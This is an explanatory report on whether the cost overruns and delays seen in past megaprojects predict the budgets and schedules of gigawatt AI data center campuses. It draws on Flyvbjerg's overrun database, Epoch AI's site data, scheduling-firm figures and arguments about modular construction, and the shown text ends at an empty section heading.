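# Megaproject cost overruns and delays as a guide to AI data center construction

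## How overruns are measured and what an AI campus consists of

Megaprojects are very large construction, engineering and technology projects, such as dams, high-speed railways, nuclear power plants and national computer systems. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) describes them as costing roughly a billion dollars or more, taking years, and involving many public and private parties. Flyvbjerg estimates that nine in ten cost more than planned.

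In the mid-2020s AI companies began building megaprojects called gigawatt campuses, which are data center sites designed to draw about one gigawatt of power or more. Including its chips, such a campus costs tens of billions of dollars. Lenders, utilities and AI companies all plan around its promised price and completion date, so it matters whether the record of older projects applies. But two people can disagree about whether a finished campus overran its budget or schedule without either being wrong, because they may have started from different estimates, counted different costs, or chosen different completion dates.

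### Cost overrun and slippage

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) defines cost overrun as actual cost divided by estimated cost. A ratio of 1.0 means on budget, and 1.52, the paper's average for defense projects, means 52 percent over. The paper excludes inflation and uses as its baseline the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money to build.

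Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the estimated and actual costs used to measure overruns usually exclude interest on loans. This omission matters for a campus built on borrowed money. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France went 80 percent over budget on construction and 140 percent over on financing.

Slippage is the time by which a project misses its baseline date. Dams run 45 percent late on average in Flyvbjerg's figures, so a dam planned to take ten years from the decision to build until it operates would take 14.5 years on average. Overruns are harder to measure on unfinished projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) uses the latest cost estimates for three unfinished facilities, accepting only projects that are at least 75 percent complete, and warns that this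 may understate the risk. Most gigawatt campuses are also unfinished, so the same warning applies to them.

Flyvbjerg's group measures overruns from the estimate available at the investment decision, because only that estimate can show whether the people who approved a project had good information. Two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, would start from the budget at contract signing, and object that the earlier baseline inflates the results. *Make or Break*, which takes the critics' side, also notes that overruns are larger when measured from the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the earlier baseline produces larger overruns, but reply that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, not the decision to invest. That seems right, and it means an overrun figure is close to useless unless its baseline is stated.

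### One invented project, several overruns

A hypothetical campus ends up costing $15 billion, excluding chips, and opens in July 2026. The developer gave three estimates along the way.

| Baseline | Estimated cost | Promised opening | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement, January 2022 | $10 billion | January 2025 | 1.50 | 18 |
| Final investment decision, January 2023 | $12 billion | July 2025 | 1.25 | 12 |
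| Construction contract, January 2024 | $13.5 billion | January 2026 | 1.11 | 6 |

Now take out inflation. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts the 2025 rise in the cost per watt of a conventional data center at 5.5 percent. If prices rose at that rate throughout, and the average dollar went out two years after the investment decision, the $15 billion shrinks to about $13.5 billion in 2023 prices. The overrun falls from 1.25 to 1.12. (This assumes the $12 billion was itself in 2023 prices. If it already contained an allowance for inflation, deflating only the final cost would flatter the developer.)

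Changes in scope also affect the ratio. If $1.5 billion of the final bill paid for a gas plant that the owner added after the decision, excluding that plant lowers the ratio to 1.01. The same campus could therefore be reported as 50 percent or 1 percent over budget, depending on how the overrun is measured.

The managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two Danish sea crossings, objected when *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) counted the cost of design changes that politicians had approved. They also wanted a baseline set after those changes. The researchers refused both requests because they were not measuring the managers' responsibility.

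Scope can also shrink. If the invented developer had dropped a quarter of the buildings and still spent exactly $12 billion, the project would look on budget even though each megawatt cost a third more than planned. The developer Crusoe, for example, cut its plan for the Goodnight AI campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. When a project's size has changed, cost per megawatt is a safer comparison than total cost.

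The effect of the baseline is just as large in real data. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, report that estimates rose by 63.4 percent on average between the first figure and the formal decision to build. For the 37 projects where they could split the later changes by phase, estimates rose another 19.7 percent before construction started, and costs then fell 4.5 percent during construction. Measured only from the start of construction, Dutch projects would appear to come in under budget.

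The public mostly sees the announced price of an AI campus, and seldom the figure that a board approved. A campus measured from its announcement will therefore tend to look worse than a dam measured from its investment decision, even if the two performed identically. The investment decision can also be hard to date. McKinsey's *The capex crucible* gives lead times of 12 to 24 months or longer for generators, transformers and switchgear, and describes owners who order them early to avoid delays, so some of the money may be spent well before construction starts.

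### The parts of a campus

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI. One of the best documented is the campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate program. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the campus covers 875 acres and takes a few thousand workers around two years to build.

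Land is cheap compared with the rest of a campus. Developers usually need building, water and air quality permits to use it. The air permit covers the data center's emergency diesel generators and any gas turbines on the site. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a planned campus from the permit applications, which often include blueprints and the number of buildings.

The buildings hold racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does not run AI. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large machines outside then expel the heat from the water. Some campuses use chillers and evaporative towers, while others use air-cooled chillers, which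 blow outside air over refrigerator coils and consume far less water. Both kinds of equipment are large enough for Epoch AI to identify in satellite images.

Electricity reaches the racks through substations, transformers and switchgear. It comes from the grid, from on-site generation (power plants at the campus for its own use), or from one and then the other. The plan for Abilene was to run on its own gas plant first and add a grid connection later. A campus also needs a network linking the chips to each other and fiber cable linking the site to the outside world.

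### Facility power and IT power

"One gigawatt" can mean two different things. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw: servers, storage and network. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a simple formula:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to the capacity of its IT equipment, rather than a ratio of average consumption. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. Across the 96 sites in its database, facility power totals 19.6 gigawatts and IT power totals 15.1 gigawatts, a ratio of about 1.3.

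Whether a campus counts as a gigawatt campus can depend on whether IT power or facility power is measured. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, was the only site that had passed a gigawatt of IT power by November, at 1,037 megawatts. Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power, but at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, its facility power is about 1,150 megawatts.

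Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which makes the uncertainty for a single site as large as the gap between the two definitions. A campus typically draws 60 to 80 percent of its capacity on average, so a low electricity reading does not prove that it is unfinished.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion is for construction, which covers the buildings with their cooling and electrical equipment, the land, and the utility works. The total is about $30 billion per gigawatt of *facility* power. Comparing an announced price in one unit with a final cost in the other therefore produces a false overrun or saving of about a quarter.

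*图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's model by the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives a finer breakdown. It spreads the capital cost over the life of each part, which gives $5.02 billion a year for servers, $1.17 billion for the network, $1.39 billion for the facility, $20 million for utility works and $13 million for land. Servers and network make up 81 percent of this annual total. That share is too high for studying overruns, because servers wear out faster than buildings and so carry a heavier annual charge. Dividing the annual figures by Epoch AI's conversion factors (0.24 for servers and network, 0.13 for facilities) gives up-front costs of roughly $21 billion for servers, $5 billion for the network and $11 billion for the facility, which puts the share of servers and network nearer two-thirds.

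Other estimates are similar. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost at $41 billion per gigawatt, also with about two-thirds for IT equipment. The investment firm Bernstein estimates $34.6 to $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026). Foxconn's chairman put the cost as high as $47 billion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. For construction, the figures for conventional cloud sites in KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) add up to about $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt, before substations and tenants' fit-out. Liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent, according to Turner & Townsend's benchmark. Epoch AI's breakdown assumes that all power comes from the grid, so a campus with its own gas plant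 should cost more.

Combining chips and construction in one budget can hide a large construction overrun. Suppose construction costs $18 billion instead of the planned $12 billion, a 50 percent overrun, while the chips cost $26 billion as expected. The total for the campus rises from $38 billion to $44 billion, which is only 16 percent over budget. Conversely, a jump in chip prices would push the campus over budget even if construction went as planned.

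Epoch AI calculated its $31.2 billion figure for Abilene by multiplying the site's estimated power by the standard rate it applies to every site. The figure is useful for judging scale, but it cannot show whether Abilene ran over budget because it does not come from anyone's accounts. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) put the standard rate at $44 billion in November 2025. The drop to $38 billion since then reflects a revision to Epoch AI's model, not savings by builders.

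### Who does what

At Abilene, OpenAI uses the chips, Oracle owns them, and Crusoe develops the campus. This division of labor is common. An AI company rents computing capacity from a cloud provider, which buys the chips and either builds its own data center or leases one from a developer. The developer finds the land, obtains the permits, raises money and hires a general contractor, who manages the building site and its many subcontractors. A utility studies and builds the grid connection. Infrastructure funds, banks and private lenders help finance the work, and Van Nieuwerburgh writes that their role is growing as spending exceeds the cloud companies' own cash.

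Each of these parties has its own budget and deadline. The builder's price in KPMG's benchmark excludes substations, fiber connections and the fitting-out of the computer halls, though the chips can't run without them. A contractor can therefore finish on time and on budget while the AI company is still waiting for a transformer.

### The dates called completion

AI campuses open one building at a time. Epoch AI's sample record for Abilene, dated March 24, 2026, shows two buildings operating with 206 megawatts of IT power. Two more looked complete but were not fully operational. A fifth still had light construction work, and a sixth lacked its chillers.

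Each of those buildings passes several points that people call completion. The roof goes on, and the structure looks finished from above. The developer hands the building over to its tenant, sometimes with everything but the chips installed, including the electrical and cooling equipment, and sometimes as a powered shell, which has a finished exterior and a power connection but an interior the tenant must still fit out. Power may come on before or after the handover. The tenant installs and connects racks, then starts running work on the chips. The campus reaches full capacity when its last building has passed all these points.

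Companies differ on which of these points they announce. Epoch AI notes that some call a site operational once it draws power, and others once the first cluster of chips is online. For its own "first operational" date, Epoch AI often assumes 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling and power equipment is not yet in place. That is reasonable for a database, but it may miss delays inside the building, which satellites cannot see. Epoch AI also records when a campus first reaches one gigawatt of facility power, though a campus with larger plans is still unfinished at that point.

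An AI campus can take a long time to go from first opening to full capacity, even when nothing goes wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to start operating in March 2026 and the whole campus in September 2027. Even if the campus kept to that schedule, news reports could give opening dates eighteen months apart, depending on whether they counted the first phase or the whole campus.

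## The case that AI campuses will run over like other large projects

The case starts from a database that Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has been building with colleagues for over two decades. It covers more than 16,000 projects of 23 types, from roads to Olympic Games. In their 2026 paper on modular projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare costs for the 11,011 projects whose figures they could put on a consistent basis. The figures come from owners' accounts, auditors' and official reports, and academic studies. They excluded interviews, questionnaires and newspaper stories.

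The record of past megaprojects applies to AI campuses, despite their newness, if overruns come from planning rather than technology. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, summarizes Flyvbjerg's view as roughly this, that a megaproject's particular features matter little and the attitudes of the people behind it explain the overrun.

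### Overruns by project type

The table gives seven of the 23 types, with overruns measured from the final investment decision and without inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun (actual ÷ estimate) | Share of projects above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 4.0% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% |
| Fossil thermal power | 136 | 1.18 | 15.4% |
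| Buildings | 186 | 1.58 | 28.5% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |

The table has no row for data centers. A gigawatt campus contains buildings, computers, substations and often a gas plant, so four of these rows could apply. In Epoch AI's model, construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That would rise to $14.2 billion with the average overrun for fossil thermal plants, but to $19 billion with the average for buildings.

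The IT row fits AI campuses worst, despite its name. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, covers 5,392 IT projects that cost $56.5 billion in total, an average of about $10 million each. Most of the risk in such projects comes from making a new system work inside an organization, which differs from installing thousands of identical racks.

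In its 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg's group lists data centers, along with batteries, as further examples of "modular natives", its term for things built from a repeated standard unit, and calls for data on them. The group does not put data centers at the risky end of the table. So anyone who uses Flyvbjerg's record to predict large overruns at AI campuses is going further than Flyvbjerg has.

Size is still a reason to look at the lower rows. Locatelli describes a study of 245 large dams in which three in four ran over budget, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 96 percent. Bigger dams overran more, while the type of dam and the decade of construction made no difference. A gigawatt campus is many times larger than the data centers most builders have worked on, so experience with those may be a poor guide.

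People often summarize the record of megaprojects with a single number, the share that meet their budget, schedule and promised benefits together. Staehr's *Rail Baltica* gives Flyvbjerg's figure as one percent, rounded up from the 0.5 percent in *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with Dan Gardner. The book says 8.5 percent meet both budget and schedule. In 2014 Flyvbjerg had estimated one in a thousand by multiplying three chances of one in ten. That multiplication is valid only if budget, schedule and benefits are independent, but late projects usually cost more.

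Even the 0.5 percent figure is less useful than it sounds, because the test behind it ignores the size of a failure. A campus that opened a week late with every chip rented out would fail, just as the worst nuclear plant would. The test is also crude on benefits, because the database measures them only by demand in the first year of operation, as Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*. The figures by project type are a much better basis for a forecast.

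### Fat tails

The average cost overrun in IT doesn't describe a typical project, because extreme overruns are not rare. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Budzier found an average cost overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 projects, but one project in six ran over by 200 percent on average. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average.

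A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. Flyvbjerg's group describes the tail with a formula called the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is the cost overrun as a ratio, m is the point where the tail begins, and x is any overrun larger than m. The formula gives the chance that a project in the tail has an overrun above x. The exponent a controls how quickly large overruns become rare, and a smaller a means a fatter tail. The 2026 paper estimates a at 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for all other projects.

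Suppose a campus has a construction estimate of $12 billion and has already spent $18 billion, an overrun of 1.5. Let the tail begin there, so that m = 1.5. The chance that the final bill passes $36 billion, an overrun of 3, is (1.5/3)^2.63, or 16 percent, if the campus behaves like a modular native. If it behaves like the other projects, the chance is (1.5/3)^0.97, or 51 percent. The gap widens further out:

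| Final cost above | Overrun above | Chance if a = 2.63 | Chance if a = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | 3 | 16% | 51% |
| $72 billion | 6 | 2.6% | 26% |
| $144 billion | 12 | 0.4% | 13% |

The average overrun in the tail is am/(a − 1). With a = 2.63, that is 2.42, or about $29 billion for this campus. The average grows without limit as a falls toward 1, and it is infinite when a is 1 or less. When a is exactly 1, half as many projects reach an overrun twice as large. Projects with overruns between 3 and 6 are therefore half as common as those between 1.5 and 3, but their overruns are twice as large, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, without end. The variance, which measures spread by squaring each project's distance from the average, is already infinite when a is 2 or less, because squaring gives extreme projects more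 weight.

No campus will cost an infinite amount, of course. An owner facing a bill of $144 billion would cancel. The practical meaning of an infinite mean is that the average of past projects is a bad guide to the next one, because a few new disasters can always push it up. The group's IT data may be an example: the average overrun was 27 percent in the 2011 sample and 73 percent in the far larger 2026 sample. (The mix of projects may also have changed, so this is only suggestive.)

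But more than half of the "other" projects behind the 0.97 are IT projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) estimated the exponent separately for each of the 23 project types, and IT was the only one at 1 or below. By the paper's numbers, dropping IT from the "other" group also lowers its mean overrun from 1.54 to about 1.33, while the share of projects above 1.5 stays near 19 percent. So large overruns are common outside IT, but there is no good evidence that a campus faces infinite-mean risk.

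The formula also doesn't work for modest overruns. About half of all the projects ran over budget. If the tail began at 1.0 with a = 0.97, about a third of the "other" projects would have overrun by more than 50 percent, but only 18.7 percent did. The Pareto curve describes extreme overruns, and the table by project type is a safer guide to smaller ones.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) suggest that extreme overruns are so common because parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can set off faults in others. Their computer simulation of such chain reactions produced the same kind of tail. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) describes a similar chain for AI campuses, in which a transformer shortage delays the grid connection, the developer brings in emergency generators to cover the gap, and the generators need new permits. It is unknown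 whether such chains are long enough to triple a campus's cost.

### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg blames overruns mainly on optimism and strategic misrepresentation, his term for knowingly understating a project's cost or overstating its benefits to get it approved. Locatelli quotes him as saying that optimism is self-deception and misrepresentation is lying, but that both lead to the same bad forecast.

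A schedule can be too optimistic even when each estimate in it is reasonable. Suppose a data hall needs its power, cooling, network and chips before it can open, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by the planned date. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them will be ready by then is only 41 percent. A manager who checks them one at a time will see four good forecasts and expect to open on schedule.

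Real schedules have far more parts. In Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* (2025), Atif Ansar, who co-founded the scheduling company Foresight, mentions 10,000 activities for a very large data center. The completion date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of activities that have to follow one another. Ansar says schedules very commonly have far too few activities on that path because planners have linked them incorrectly. A missing link makes the chain look shorter than it is, so the software gives a date that is too early. He also describes projects that look healthy in reports to executives while the underlying schedule is in trouble.

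A race makes these problems worse because careful planning takes time. Edward Merrow, who founded the consultancy Independent Project Analysis, studied 318 industrial megaprojects and put schedule pressure near the top of his list of mistakes. According to Locatelli's summary of his results, projects with thorough early engineering usually kept to their budgets, while those that began with little more than a concept were likely to go over budget by 50 percent or more. An AI company takes this risk when it announces a campus before its engineers have finished the design.

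Officials who deliberately understate the cost of a public project do so to win funding over competing projects. AI companies seldom need a parliament's approval, but they compete for investors, tenants, grid capacity and tax breaks, so they also have people to persuade. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf argue that some companies announce huge spending plans partly to intimidate rivals, reassure investors or win government incentives, and that they never fully intended to build some of that capacity on the original timeline. Developers also file several grid requests for the same project because a place in the queue costs little.

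The same pressure applies to completion dates. A developer who honestly promises a tenant delivery in 36 months may lose the lease to one who promises 24. Penalties for late delivery discourage unrealistic promises only if they cost the developer more than losing the tenant would.

Bluffing about capacity should lead to a gap between what is announced and what is built, but it is little guide to what happens after the investment decision. A company that announces five gigawatts to impress investors and then commits money to one may still build that gigawatt on budget. Optimism in the engineering schedule is more dangerous for lenders because it remains in the plan they finance.

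Flyvbjerg accepts in KHL's *Megaprojects* that problems such as bad ground and late equipment, which many people in construction would blame for overruns, are real causes. But he says planners had data on how often these problems occur and ignored it. The same would apply to a campus waiting for a transformer. Ansar and his co-authors put lead times for power transformers at two to three years, so a developer who allowed one year was too optimistic, regardless of how the delivery company performed.

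This is a fair point about planners, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any delay can be blamed on optimism if somebody could have seen it coming. The theory also doesn't explain delays caused by a queue that gets longer after the developer has committed the money.

### Figures from two scheduling companies

With no data centers in Flyvbjerg's table, the case has to lean on two companies that sell scheduling software to people who build them.

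The first is Foresight. Ansar says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centers are delayed and that the average delay is 34 percent. He adds that a two-year project takes close to three years, which is an exaggeration, since 34 percent of 24 months is about eight months. The average delay is somewhat smaller than the 45 percent that Flyvbjerg reports for dams.

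These numbers come from a good source. Foresight collects its customers' schedule files from Primavera P6 and Microsoft Project, ideally every month from a project's announcement until it is finished, so it has both the original and actual completion dates. But customers can opt out of sharing, and those with the most embarrassing schedules have the most reason to do so. Ansar told Telecom Ramblings that Foresight served almost one in five data center operators, but did not give the number of projects behind the averages.

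The age of the data is a bigger problem. The 34 percent average covers projects completed as of 2022, before anyone had built a gigawatt campus. Ansar says overruns got worse in 2023 and 2024, but he gives no figures for those years.

He puts the average cost overrun for the older projects at only 6 percent. That would place data centers between solar farms and transmission lines in Flyvbjerg's table, though Foresight may not measure from the same baseline. If these numbers are right, conventional data centers used to finish nearly as late as dams but nearly as close to budget as solar farms. That makes it harder to use Foresight's figures to predict large cost overruns.

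The second company, nPlan, reports in *The Data Center Delivery Problem* that 60 percent of data center projects slip by more than three months, 88 percent face delays before the foundations are in, and a $1 billion facility "routinely becomes" a $1.3 billion one. The company bases these figures on 750,000 past project schedules. It doesn't say how many of them were for data centers, when those were built or what baseline it used.

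The two sets of delay figures are roughly consistent. Three months is an eighth of a two-year schedule, so nine in ten projects could be late while only six in ten are late by that much. A contractor can also sometimes make up for an early delay and finish on time. The cost figures, 6 percent and 30 percent, are much further apart. The boom may explain some of the difference, but nPlan's number looks more like an illustration than an average.

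Both companies gain if builders believe that delays are common and that better scheduling would prevent them. nPlan, which offers software that forecasts which activities threaten a project's key dates, states flatly that the bottleneck is execution, not permits or chips. Ansar told Fierce Network that the key risk was "not power or supply chain" but poor estimation. But in 2026 he wrote with Lezak and Wolf that grid interconnection was "perhaps the most acute bottleneck." The two statements are compatible if planners should have allowed for a known interconnection queue, but his emphasis has clearly shifted.

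Ansar is also one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors, so Foresight's figures are not quite independent confirmation. They are decent evidence that ordinary data centers usually finish late, but only a starting point for a gigawatt campus.

### The dispute over the data

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, the critics who wanted a later baseline, also object much more broadly to Flyvbjerg's work. Their main target is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), a study of 258 transport projects subtitled "Error or Lie?". They dispute its measure of overruns, its choice of projects, and its conclusions about the people who made the estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend all three at length in their 2018 reply. The exchange was somewhat heated on both sides.

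The critics cite five studies of highway projects in American states as more reliable evidence on baselines. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answer that those studies measure from the budget at contract signing, and that the projects in them cost a few million dollars or less on average, against $349 million in the 2002 sample. This reply is convincing, but it also casts doubt on applying the database to AI. If small highway contracts are too different from large transport projects to be compared with them, data centers may be too.

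The sampling objection is stronger. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that the 258 projects do not represent transport projects in general, and they accuse Flyvbjerg's team of cherry-picking. The team replies that it included every project with valid and reliable data, and that it had already warned in the 2002 paper that the sample was probably unrepresentative. It thinks true overruns are probably larger than those in the sample, because well-run projects keep better records and managers with bad results prefer not to share them.

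That is plausible for data from project owners but less clear for data from auditors, who have good reason to look into projects that are already in trouble. The reply also stresses that later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave the same results. But the same group built these samples by expanding the original one, so any bias in how it finds projects could have persisted.

Outsiders can't easily check the database. Välilä calls it the most extensive source of its kind but notes that it is not freely accessible, and Flyvbjerg's group says the owners of the data often insist on confidentiality. The group ends the 2026 paper by asking other researchers to repeat the test with their own data.

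The critics' case is weaker on whether overruns are common at all. In Flyvbjerg's data, 86 percent of transport projects overran, close to the nine in ten that the critics call a "canard." The reply also cites an earlier study by Love himself, in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, or 95 percent, went over budget. Love measured from the contract, which should make overruns rarer.

The last objection, about motives, is the most interesting for AI campuses. The 2002 paper infers bias from results. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* explains the reasoning as it appears in later work: if honest mistakes were the cause, underruns would be about as common as overruns, but they are much rarer. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui reply that "error or lie" is a false choice. Love prefers to examine changes in a project's scope and how causes combine,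 since a cause that seems harmless alone may do damage together with another.

Selection is another, simpler explanation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that it alone can make projects run over on average, even when forecasts are honest. Suppose five developers would each need 30 months to build the same campus, and they honestly estimate 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 months, which is right on average. If the tenant signs with the developer who estimated 24, the campus opens six months late. The effect should be larger when more developers bid and when they know less about building at this scale.

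Selecting the lowest estimate can't easily explain why some projects cost three times what was estimated, but it can make overruns frequent even when planners are honest. The reason for an overrun hardly matters for forecasting. A tenant who picks the developer promising the earliest date should expect to wait longer than promised, whether that developer lied, was too hopeful, or made an honest guess that happened to be the earliest of five.

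The cause of overruns matters for the claim that they are close to inevitable, because incentives and selection can change. In a study of Swedish road and rail projects, Chapman found a typical cost overrun of 2.7 percent, and argues that this counts against the idea that optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. Flyvbjerg's group accepts that some countries do better than the global average.

Development banks are another exception. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* reports that the banks' forecasts of project profitability are unbiased by most indicators. The paper attributes this to the banks financing the projects they evaluate and having to compare results with forecasts afterward. It concludes that misrepresentation explains more of the usual bias than human psychology does. If that is right, an AI campus should keep closer to its plan when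 its lenders check the developer's dates themselves and stand to lose money if those dates are wrong.

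## The case that repeated modular units keep AI campuses on plan

Optimism and the need to win approval can't fully explain overruns. Solar developers have both, yet solar farms go over budget by only 1 percent on average, compared with 120 percent for nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats one panel many thousands of times, while most nuclear plants are one-offs. If an AI campus is modular in the way a solar farm is, it should stay near its budget even when its planners are too optimistic.

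### Why repetition should reduce risk

The theory starts from *Design Rules* (2000), in which Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark define a module as a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other but only weakly on the parts of other units. People can design, build and replace each module separately, as long as they follow a few shared rules about how the modules fit together. A shipping container is a good example, because a crane operator needs to know its dimensions but not its contents. Most things fall somewhere between this extreme and bespoke construction, where a change to one part can force changes to many others.

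Modular construction should lower risk by confining errors to one module. A leaking coolant pipe in one hall delays that hall but not the next, so it can't set off the kind of chain reaction that Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect in extreme IT overruns.

Separate errors also partly cancel out. Suppose a campus has eight buildings, and the cost of each typically misses its estimate by 20 percent in one direction or the other. The typical miss for the whole campus is then

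campus miss = building miss × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Here n is the number of buildings and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The campus typically misses by 7 percent if the errors are unrelated, 15 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent if it is 1.

Identical buildings are likely to have the same faults, since they share a design, a contractor and often a supplier of switchgear. A mistake that would affect only one bespoke building is repeated in every copy of a standard unit. Repetition therefore reduces risk most when builders have tested the unit before copying it, and an AI company in a hurry may not wait for those tests.

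Crews should also get better with practice. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labor needed for the next plane by 20 percent. At that rate, the eighth building on a campus would need about half the labor of the first. But AI campuses often have several buildings under construction at once, and crews can't learn much from one that is still unfinished. Learning also can't prevent an overrun if planners have already assumed the savings in the budget.

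Finally, a modular project can start earning before it is finished. CleanTechnica's *Unpacking the Iron Law of Projects* (2023) gives the example of a wind farm, which can sell power from its first ten turbines while the rest are still going up, whereas an unfinished dam sells none. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts a cloud company's revenue at $12 to $15 million a year per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center building that opens six months before its neighbors would bring in $600 to $750 million in that time.

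Opening some buildings before the rest are finished makes an overrun easier to bear, but it doesn't make the whole campus finish on time. If each of eight buildings independently has a 90 percent chance of opening on schedule, the chance that all eight will is only 43 percent, but on average more than seven will. A lender would much prefer that to a single large building with a 43 percent chance of opening on schedule.

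### What builders repeat at a campus

Large technology companies were reusing data center designs long before the AI boom. Meta (2025) describes its usual site as five or more identical buildings. A larger share of each building now comes from a factory.

Bontigui and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis distinguish two terms that vendors often blur. A prefabricated part is made in a factory, and a modular part is also a self-contained unit, such as a complete electrical room that workers bolt into place. The distinction matters here because a factory can also make a one-off part, which has none of the benefits of repetition.

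Builders can't prefabricate the ground, so grading and foundations stay on site. Almost everything above them can come in standard pieces:

- **Building shell.** Each of Crusoe's buildings at Abilene used about 672 factory-made wall panels. Crews put up 15 to 20 a day and had the building weatherproof in under eight weeks.
- **Power.** The developer QTS repeats a factory-built unit with 1.5 megawatts of backup power and switchgear, paired with its own generator.
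- **Cooling.** Suppliers deliver pumps, tanks and leak detection on one frame, and the site crew connects two coolant loops and a power feed.
- **Computer halls.** Amazon's Project Houdini builds sections of the hall about 45 feet long and trucks them in, which cuts the time to prepare a hall for servers from as much as 15 weeks to two or three.

The racks are modular too, and together with the network they account for about two-thirds of a campus's cost. That part of the budget looks much more like spending on a solar farm, which is built from repeated units, than spending on a dam.

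Bontigui and colleagues reconstructed the schedule of a 50-megawatt AI building step by step. They estimate that getting from groundbreaking to readiness for servers takes 18 to 24 months with conventional methods and 12 to 18 months with a fully modular design, a reduction of about 36 percent. The cost falls by only about 8 percent, because equipment such as a transformer costs the same wherever it is installed. Vendors advertise savings of 50 to 85 percent, but usually for a single step, such as hanging the overhead power lines in a hall.

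A construction method can be faster without being more predictable. A building promised in 12 months and finished in 18 is six months late, even though it took less time than one promised in 24 months and finished on schedule. If developers respond to modular construction by promising earlier dates, their projects could run just as late as before.

The evidence on predictability is mixed. Factory-built equipment is supposed to pass more than 95 percent of its inspections the first time, against 60 to 70 percent for work done on site. But operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modular products have had reliability problems. When a field crew has to repair a module, the project loses the time it saved by using the factory.

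A modular campus also has to be tested as a whole at the end of construction. During this stage, called commissioning, engineers run the utility feed, generators, batteries and cooling together and simulate failures. Commissioning takes three to eight months, and a module that worked perfectly in the factory can still fail then, because these systems are first connected on site. Even advocates of modular design don't standardize everything. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* recommends standardizing 60 to 80 percent of the design and adapting the rest to the site.

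### The test on 11,011 projects

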